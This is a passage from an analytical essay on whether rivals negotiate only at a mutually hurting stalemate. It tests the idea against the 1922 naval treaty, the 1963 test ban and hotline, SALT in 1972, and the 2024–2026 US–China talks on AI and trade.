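All of this evidence comes from wars, as do Schrodt and colleagues' monthly event counts. In Angola the parties could count brigades, aircraft and the sick. The clash at Calueque killed a few people and gave both armies a fair idea of the losses a further advance would bring. Two states that compete over a technology have no such quick test of strength. Each can go on believing that its next technical advance will be decisive, and the worst losses, if they come, lie in the future. Zartman's example of South Africa in the early 1990s, where negotiators acted on a catastrophe they foresaw, is closer to the US–China case, but that conflict was also violent.

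The evidence about the way out depends less on violence. South Africa found it hard to believe that Cuba wanted to leave, and the United States was confused by a build-up that turned out to be a prelude to withdrawal. Similar problems could arise between any two governments that distrust each other. The major powers' settlement over Cambodia is perhaps the nearest parallel to a rivalry between states that are not fighting each other. By 1990, however, Cambodia was an obstacle to relationships that those powers valued more. AI is much more central to the competition between the United States and China, so a general wish for better relations may not be enough.

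The coercive cases apply least to the US and China, because they require an outsider much stronger than both parties, and no state can force terms on Washington and Beijing together. Any stalemate over AI will have to come from the competition itself or from something one government does to the other, as in a proposal for deliberate deadlock that a later section examines. The Bosnian Serbs' behaviour in July 1995 is relevant to the second possibility. They escalated before they were willing to negotiate, when pressure convinced them that their position was about to get worse.

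## Two arms races that led to treaties

Britain, Japan and the United States agreed in 1922 to end a race to build battleships. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear agreements in 1963 and limited their missiles in 1972. None of these governments had fought the others to a standstill first, so the two arms races resemble the US–China competition over AI more closely than the wars in Angola or Bosnia do. Zartman left open whether rivals who foresee a painful deadlock will negotiate before they reach it, and both races bear on that question.

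### Battleships

Most of the nine countries that met in Washington in November 1921 had been on the winning side in the First World War, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Three of them, the United States, Britain and Japan, were now building or planning new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) with one another in mind. Britain had suggested a conference, and on its first day Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pointed out that his country could afford to outbuild the other two. He then offered to scrap a large part of the American fleet, including ships still under construction, if Britain and Japan would do the same. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* quotes a naval historian who wrote that the other powers greeted the offer "with almost indecent haste".

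They signed a treaty three months later. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gives the three powers tonnage quotas in the ratio 5:5:3, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers agreed not to start building any new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty's schedules list the ships that each of the three kept and gave up.

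| | Quota in tons | Capital ships kept | Completed ships scrapped | Ships given up before completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 | 20 | 4 building or projected |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 10 | 6, and 8 more not yet begun |

The last column gives some idea of what continuing the race would have cost. The United States would have had to finish 13 capital ships and Japan 14. Each new class of ships would have given the other powers a reason to order more. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference, the quotas were below the tonnage the powers already had, so most of them also had to scrap ships in service.

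The treaty's preamble states the aim of reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", and all three governments wanted to save money. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, moderate Japanese politicians feared that an arms race would damage the economy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that a limit would force the Americans to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan in the Pacific. Britain still had the most tonnage, and its quota guaranteed equality with the United States, which was richer and could have overtaken it. The American government gave up a lead that it would have gained only if Congress had kept paying for construction, and Senator William Borah was campaigning for negotiated cuts instead.

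Japan got less than the ratio it had wanted, but it also obtained an agreement that the three powers would build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. This ruled out stronger American bases in the Philippines and Guam, and stronger British ones in Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had to cross the ocean and fight near Japan without a secure base there, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still hope to defend its own waters. A companion treaty ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which removed the danger that the United States might face both navies.

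The treaty gave no one a right to inspect anything. It listed by name every ship that each navy could keep. Building a battleship takes years and a large shipyard, so a government could hardly have added one in secret. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a replacement, and report the ship's displacement and main dimensions. It had to make a condemned ship unfit for war within six months, by removing the guns, the ammunition and either the side armour or the main engines, and finish scrapping it within eighteen months. The treaty's weak point was that each government measured its own ships, and an outsider would have found it much harder to detect a few thousand extra tons on one ship than to count hulls.

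The treaty set a maximum size for each cruiser but no overall total, so the navies could keep competing in cruisers. It was to run until the end of 1936, and any power that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Anton Leicht, whose case for drafting AI agreements early comes up in a later section, uses the treaty as an example.

### Test-ban talks before the Cuban crisis

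*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In early 1954 fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing grew in many countries. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, which put Washington under pressure to follow.

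That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Talks opened on 31 October 1958, and all three governments stopped testing for nearly three years.

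Inspection held up the talks from then on. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban with a temporary halt to small underground tests. They hoped their leaders would settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, ending hopes of a deal at the summit. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, carried out 31 tests in three months. In a Gallup poll that July, Americans had already favoured testing by two to one. Kennedy resumed underground tests in September 1961 and atmospheric tests the following April.

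The Americans first asked for about 20 inspections a year and came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviets usually offered 3, withdrew that offer in late 1961, and returned to 2 or 3 at the end of 1962. Negotiators might have split the difference, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected to having foreign inspectors at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Such exposure was part of why Eisenhower had valued inspection, which he saw as a way of opening up Soviet society.

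At least one side also still hoped to gain an advantage through testing. As late as April 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could achieve or maintain superiority. Five years of talks had given the two governments detailed proposals and a good knowledge of each other's objections, but had not persuaded the American military that more tests would be pointless.

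### The agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. During the crisis the two leaders had no quick and reliable way to communicate. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, both governments had already proposed better communications earlier that year, but as part of much larger disarmament plans. In December the Americans proposed the idea again as a measure the two sides could adopt apart from those plans, and the two countries signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

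The agreement was modest, since neither government had to give up weapons or trust the other's figures. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (FAS, 1963), each promised to keep its own end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". The United States used the link during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent the Soviets from misreading American fleet movements. Some people now compare a US–China channel for AI incidents to it.

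The test ban took a less direct course. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe a letter of 19 December 1962 in which Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections. The two sides then argued for months about how many inspections to allow. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised to hold no more atmospheric tests if others also refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer on inspections but said he would accept a ban covering only the atmosphere, space and water, where both sides could detect violations without inspectors. The American and British negotiators arrived in mid-July and agreed on a treaty with the Soviets in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

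Kennedy still had to get the treaty through the Senate, where opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have defeated it. He won their support by promising an extensive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### Did the crisis create a ripe moment?

Many people believe the crisis caused the two agreements because they followed it so closely. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the crisis as the first impetus for true nuclear arms control, because it shook the leaders on both sides. In Zartman's terms it was a precipice, a catastrophe narrowly avoided. Burr and Montford also think it increased both sides' interest in a test ban. Khrushchev's letter came within two months of the crisis and changed a position he had held for about a year.

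The crisis cannot explain the contents of the test ban, because the United States had already proposed in 1959, 1961 and 1962 a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* notes that the new American arms control agency had helped work out a version that needed no on-site inspection. This fits Zartman's view that proposals are usually available long before the parties want them. But Khrushchev kept rejecting the limited ban until the late spring of 1963, more than half a year after the crisis.

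Comparing what the same two governments could and could not agree on is more informative. Within a year of the crisis they had a hotline, which needed no verification, and a ban on the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. They failed to ban underground tests because the Americans would not accept a ban without inspectors. Whether each side could check on the other explains much of the difference. Fear does not explain it, since the leaders had been equally frightened in all three cases.

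Verification does not explain the timing, however. The atmospheric ban that Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed in September 1961 would have needed no inspectors either, and Moscow turned it down. Fear of fallout does not explain the timing either, because it was already strong in the 1950s. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, do call the treaty a direct response to growing concern about environmental damage from testing, and that concern helps to explain why the governments banned only the tests that spread fallout.

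Several things had changed between September 1961 and July 1963. One was the missile crisis. The nuclear powers had also carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so another round in the atmosphere may have seemed less urgent. And the Soviet Union's quarrel with China had become much worse. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing. At about the same time, Beijing's representative, Deng Xiaoping, was attacking Soviet policy at a separate meeting. Kennedy also hoped to restrain China's nuclear programme, and the Soviets worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons.

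Most likely, the crisis made both leaders more willing to seek agreement, while verification and the American military's terms determined what they could sign. The crisis had its clearest effect on the hotline, because it exposed the problem that the hotline fixed. It did not produce a stalemate in the arms race, which continued with underground testing.

The treaty resembles what Zartman calls an agreeing formula, which eases a conflict without settling it. Kimball and Boese observe that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. After the signing, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections, according to a history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force. A frightening incident can lead to a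 quick agreement on whatever is easiest to check, and that agreement can then make a harder one less likely.

### Why missile limits waited until 1972

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore freezing the numbers and types of their long-range missiles and bombers. That same month his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, described an American force superior enough to ensure the destruction of the Soviet Union and communist China, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. A freeze would have preserved the American lead, so the Soviets had little reason to accept it.

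Parity changed this. It required only that each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, even if their arsenals were unequal. Suppose a surprise attack destroys nine missiles in ten. A country with 100 missiles has 10 left, which an attacker with good defences might hope to stop. A country with 1,000 has 100 left, and no attacker could count on stopping them all. Once both countries can retaliate in this way, neither can win the race by adding missiles, but each must keep spending in case the other finds a way to win. Parity is in this sense a stalemate that burdens both countries with expense and danger rather than casualties.

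The figures fit this account fairly well. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department narrative, reports that the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones in 1967 and had added none since. The Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the negotiations of 1969 to 1972. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likewise argues that the two powers reached no such agreements before the 1970s because the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up.

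Soviet leaders gave other reasons for delaying talks at the time. According to a summary by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Johnson pressed for talks from early 1967, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. Yet Kosygin agreed to talks in June 1968, when neither dispute was over and relations with Washington had not improved much. The growth of the Soviet arsenal therefore better explains his change of mind, although the summary does not record his private reasons.

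Both governments had a reason to negotiate, but two events largely unrelated to missiles, an invasion and a change of president, delayed the talks by another fourteen months. The talks were planned to start on 30 September 1968, but Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, the night before the White House was due to announce a summit. Johnson tried to revive the plan in the autumn, but Richard Nixon, who had just won the presidential election, let Moscow know that he objected because he wanted to conduct the negotiations himself. The talks began in Helsinki in November 1969.

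The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted systems for shooting missiles down. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained to Congress that the two were linked because if both countries tried to defend themselves, each would need more missiles to get through the other's defences, and the additional missiles would be a reason to build more defences.

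Kissinger had not always thought so. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, reproduces a memorandum of May 1969 in which Kissinger tells Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest". The administration wanted a system with twelve sites and hoped to use it as a bargaining chip. But the Senate split evenly over funding in August 1969, and only the vice president's vote saved the programme. In April 1970 the Americans offered to let each side defend just its capital. Nixon and Kissinger probably expected a Soviet refusal that would help them in Congress, but the Soviets showed interest. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviets had scaled back their own system, probably because they recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm it.

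Limits on missiles also required a way to count them without inspectors. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how satellites made this possible. The United States first photographed the Soviet Union from orbit in August 1960. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to write, "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." Missile sites were large and did not move, so satellites were likely to find them. In 1972 Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said that this confidence had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the treaty.

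The two governments still did not discuss their spy satellites openly, so they wrote that each would use its "national technical means of verification". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or hide weapons from them. According to a State Department summary of the ABM Treaty, they also set up a Standing Consultative Commission to raise questions about compliance. The satellite operators were less confident than the diplomats, and one noted that their office's representative would have to "temper the optimism" of the people planning the negotiations.

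SALT did not cover MIRVs, the multiple warheads that the Americans were fitting to single missiles, each able to hit a separate target. Satellites could not count them, because a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside. Negotiators considered banning MIRV tests, but satellite officials reported that they could not define such a ban precisely, because American spy satellites also released several capsules to return their film to earth. Kissinger also wanted to keep MIRVs, in which the United States was ahead. As with underground tests in 1963, the two governments kept competing where verification was difficult and at least one of them still expected to gain.

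Parity and satellite verification both arrived in the late 1960s, so we cannot tell from SALT alone which mattered more. Satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for years while Moscow showed little interest in a freeze, which suggests that verification was not enough without parity. Parity might have been enough to start talks, but the Senate probably would not have accepted a limit on Soviet missiles that the United States could not count.

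### The five questions

| | Battleships, 1921–22 | Hotline and test ban, 1962–63 | Missiles and missile defence, 1967–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a deadlock? | Doubtful: the United States could have outbuilt the others | No: both sides still expected to gain from testing | Largely, though not in MIRVs |
| Does it hurt? | Mainly through expected costs | Yes: fallout, protest and fear of war | Yes: expense and the danger of a further race |
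| Do both sides see this? | All three saw the expense | Both saw the danger of war | Probably, by 1968 |
| Do both see a way out? | Yes, from the first day | Only for measures without inspectors | Yes, with satellites to count launchers |
| Can leaders commit their side? | Yes | Yes, after concessions to the American military | Yes, although Congress restricted what Nixon could offer |

Only the last column looks much like Zartman's mutually hurting stalemate. The naval case is harder for his theory to explain, because serious negotiation began while the strongest party could still have won. He could reply that Hughes was boasting about ships that Congress might never have paid for, and that a lead doesn't count if the government cannot finance it. That is a fair point, and the argument over missile defence in 1969 and 1970 supports it. But the race was not hurting the American government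 much in 1921. The government preferred a cheaper outcome that would leave its navy as strong as any other, which is closer to a mutually enticing opportunity. This seems to be one of the rare cases in which such an opportunity was enough to open talks. It suggests that governments can settle a race early, at least when they can see what it will cost and do not yet think of one another as enemies.

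The leaders at Washington were also unusually able to commit their sides, because the people who could have blocked the treaty helped to write it. The American delegation included Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, who led the two parties in the Senate, and Japan sent its navy minister.

### How AI differs

AI is much harder to count than battleships or missile silos, which were large and slow to build and had one obvious use. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so verification would require access to each side's military and economic secrets. Khrushchev's objection to inspectors therefore applies to AI on a larger scale. Satellites can find a large data centre,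 but a photograph of the building does not show what the models inside can do, just as a photograph of a silo did not show the number of warheads. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware, rather than try to limit AI as a whole.

Governments also owned the ships and missiles, so a legislature could slow a race by refusing to pay for them. This helped produce the naval treaty and the ABM Treaty. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems and raise much of the money themselves. Ferguson considers a scenario in which four American firms invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A president who wanted to give up an AI lead would have to restrain companies that expect to profit from it, and Congress could not slow the race just by declining to fund a programme.

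The greatest difference may be what the competitors expect to win. Each additional battleship or missile added a little military strength, and by the late 1960s neither superpower expected the next hundred missiles to settle the Cold War. Some American leaders, however, talk about AI as a race that someone will win. Ferguson quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." In the volume that includes Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, James Fearon argues that such a decisive victory is unlikely because even very advanced AI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks it is about to win permanently does not consider itself in a stalemate, even if it is mistaken.

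Ferguson nevertheless wants the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI now, without waiting for parity. He compares the American position to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks China needs an agreement because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American cyberattack. Without an agreement, he fears, China might act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, whose manufacturers make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He wants the two countries to use their joint lead to prevent anyone else from obtaining models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws.

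The history only partly supports Ferguson. Japan was behind in 1921 and accepted a limit for much the same reason he gives for China, that it would also bind a stronger rival, but the Soviet Union ignored a similar offer when it was behind in 1964. Japan faced a country that could outbuild it indefinitely, while the Soviet Union could expect to catch up, and did so within a few years. If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up in AI, they have the same reason to wait as the Soviets had. Ferguson's argument that the United States should restrain itself has a similar problem. He thinks the country cannot afford an uncontrolled race, given its debts, but he also describes an administration whose declared strategy is global dominance in AI.

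## The first US–China government talks on AI in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said that it was stuck in the AI competition or that the competition was hurting it more than it could bear. Zartman argues that rivals negotiate seriously only when they feel both stuck and hurt in this way. If he is right, it is unclear why the two governments held the Geneva talks and reached the Lima understanding.

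### How the meeting came about

Biden and Xi asked for the talks when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to TechCentral, Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, agreed in Beijing the following April to go ahead. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these with helping to prepare the official meeting.

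American officials tried to lower expectations. In a press call described in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024), they said they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, explain how each country was addressing them domestically, and discuss international governance. They did not want a joint statement and ruled out any cooperation on research. They also said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which excluded the export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, as given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a category broad enough to include the export controls.

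### Seven hours in Geneva

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and the Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

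*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the meeting as two different conversations, in which the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls it a mismatch. The lists of participants only partly support this. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but several of the agencies in his delegation regulate or fund technology, and the American leaders came from the White House and the State Department. The two delegations may have differed more in their instructions than in their expertise.

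Brookings adds that the talks focused on military uses of AI. Neither government mentioned these in its summary or listed defence officials among those present. But the subject did come up, since The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

The governments published separate summaries the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, translated by Geopolitechs, said China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and had taken a stern position on American restrictions. Both governments acknowledged that AI carries risks as well as opportunities. They announced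 no agreement and no date for a second meeting.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side kept turning the discussion to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Some Americans came away believing that Beijing would not discuss safety seriously until Washington lifted the controls. In public, however, the Chinese government protested against the controls without making their removal a condition. If it did set that condition in private, it later made an exception when Xi accepted the Lima understanding with the controls still in force.

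### Negotiating from the weaker position

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing sees US-proposed limits as a trap. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has described a similar suspicion in Chinese thinking about arms control. Strategists in the weaker country expect the stronger one to propose limits that preserve its lead, and to exploit any weaknesses it learns of through inspection or disclosure.

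Moscow reasoned in much the same way about inspectors and missile limits when it was behind. China had an additional reason for suspicion, because the United States was restricting its supply of chips while inviting it to discuss AI safety. To Beijing, a discussion of risk that left out the export controls could look like a request to accept limits while the gap widened.

American officials, for their part, complain that Beijing expects concessions from Washington in return for talking. They can point to August 2022, when China cut off several military channels after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and to July 2024, two months after Geneva, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to the island. Singer takes the concern seriously enough to advise against any trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax its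 controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He notes that the United States rejected such a trade in 2024.

The complaint and the suspicion reinforce each other. In Zartman's theory, a way out requires each side to expect the other to reciprocate its concessions. China asked for a concession the Americans had ruled out before the meeting, and the Americans asked China to treat AI safety as a separate matter that required no concession in return. A larger bargain was unlikely on those terms, whatever the delegates thought of the risks.

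### The understanding in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

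The leaders' statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let AI interpret early-warning data or recommend targets, even though the results might shape that decision. The United States had made a broader promise on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders' statement does not restrict AI in conventional weapons. The leaders also did not sign a treaty, define human control or arrange for anyone to check compliance.

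The two governments took a year to reach this agreement, and Washington had been pressing China and Russia for even longer to match its own declaration. Asked whether the Chinese position had changed, Sullivan said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). A reporter at the briefing noted that China had declined a few months earlier to endorse a text on military AI, negotiated in Seoul, that also called for human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan would not speculate about why Beijing had since agreed.

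### No deadlock and no shared pain

The evidence from before and during the two meetings points fairly clearly against a perceived deadlock. Sullivan said in Lima that restricting advanced chips had enhanced America's "innovation edge", and that the administration would urge its successors to continue. If the administration believed its policy was extending America's lead, it did not think it was stuck. Xi and his officials repeatedly objected to the controls, but their objections do not show that they thought China was unable to get around them.

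The controls did hurt China, though much less than the trade fight of 2025 would hurt both countries. It is hard to find any pain on the American side. Asked about the danger of handing nuclear weapons to AI, Sullivan said he did not believe the risk was imminent. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might prove unable to agree on anything in either field. That is a reason to start talking, but it falls well short of Zartman's precipice.

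It is also unclear whether the two sides saw the same danger. Singer, arguing for new talks in 2026, writes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", which implies that in 2024 it was. Both sides could see a way to agree about nuclear decisions, but neither had reason to think the other would settle the wider competition on acceptable terms.

Each president could speak for his own nuclear forces, so both were valid spokespersons on that point. Biden was less able to commit to continuing the dialogue, because he had two months left in office. Sullivan said he had received no assurances that Donald Trump would carry anything forward. Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to keep the AI dialogue going, but that they did not seem particularly interested. Xiao (2026) points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article first published in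 *Foreign Policy*, that no further official talks on AI took place for two years after Geneva.

### Why they talked anyway

Governments often meet for reasons other than reaching an agreement, such as learning about the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, made this case for the later round of talks. She said that talking lets the United States see where China is going with AI and where it succeeds or fails. She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That is a motive to meet a rival even without wanting a settlement, and it gives the rival a reason to send diplomats and say little.

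How the talks looked to other countries also mattered. "The world does expect us to talk about AI," one American official said before the Geneva meeting, adding that the United States had consulted its allies extensively about it. China used its public summary to promote the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI, a message meant at least partly for other countries. China-US Focus reported that the two governments had prepared for months and that both seemed content with an exchange of views.

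This explanation is convincing for the Geneva talks because the Americans said in advance that the talks had a limited purpose. Ripeness theory can become circular if its defenders infer from a lack of results that talks were insincere, but they do not need to make that inference here.

The leaders did agree in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, most likely because this required them to give up almost nothing. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, said at the time of the Geneva talks that human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear", in an Associated Press story that the Star Tribune ran as *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The United States had already made the promise in 2022, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine decide to launch. Verification would have been nearly impossible,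 since an outsider cannot tell who or what makes a decision inside a command bunker, but this mattered little because neither government had an obvious reason to cheat. The rule also treated both countries alike, so it avoided the trap that Sullivan says Beijing fears, in which a freeze on chips or models locks in one country's lead.

If accepting the point had no drawback for China, though, it is odd that China took so long to do so and did not endorse the Seoul text. No public source establishes the reason, but Beijing may have objected to something else in that text, or been reluctant to endorse a principle that Washington had been publicly pressing on it. Either way, the drawback was political rather than military, and a bilateral summit may have reduced it, because Xi could present the statement as an understanding between equals.

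The Lima understanding would refute Zartman only if it were a serious attempt to settle the conflict. The decision rule used earlier, S ≥ pV − (1 − p)L − c, applies when a party must choose between settling and fighting on. In the earlier example, a party that expected 20 from fighting on (the right-hand side) therefore refused a settlement worth 10. The Lima understanding left the competition running, and the United States tightened its chip controls again within three weeks of the summit. Each government could expect the same from the competition whether it agreed or not, so the right-hand side drops out and the condition becomes S ≥ 0. Even a government confident of winning would accept an agreement worth 1.

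This defence narrows the theory. If ripeness theory does not apply to agreements that leave a rivalry in place, then a lack of ripeness is no reason to delay seeking them. Many proposals for the United States and China are of this kind. Singer, for instance, wants the two governments to compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, but considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise argue that the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. Such proposals can still fail. Sharing test methods reveals more about a country's technology than the Lima statement did, so the weaker side has more reason to hesitate. A dialogue that neither government urgently needs can also lapse when one of them changes leaders, as the 2024 dialogue did.

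## The fight over chips and rare earths, 2025–2026

In 2025 the United States and China found out how quickly each could damage the other's industries. The United States raised tariffs and restricted exports of more chips. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. By the autumn the two governments had agreed to a truce. This dispute came closer to a mutually hurting stalemate than any other part of their rivalry has, but the truce covered trade and did little about AI.

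### From tariffs to a truce

Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025. China retaliated, and within ten days American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. China also began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and for a time shipments stopped worldwide. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by the undergraduate Charlie Andrade, puts China's share of global rare-earth supply at roughly 70 percent.

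That same month Washington banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had made weak enough to comply with earlier export controls. Chinese companies wanted it for inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, American officials saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint they could close.

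The damage appeared within weeks and hurt both sides, but for China as a whole it did not last. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because of the rare-earth shortage, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and orders. Chinese buyers stopped ordering American soybeans in late May. By September, halfway through their main selling season, American farmers had lost billions of dollars in sales, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Chinese companies sold about a fifth less to the United States in 2025 than in 2024, but they made up for it in other markets. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), China's total exports in September 2026 were more than 36 percent higher than a year earlier, and AI-related products drove much of the growth.

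The two governments cut the tariffs in May 2025 and then fought a second round over export controls. In late September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth rules, which covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and they put most of these measures on hold for a year. China suspended the October rules but not the licensing system it had introduced in April.

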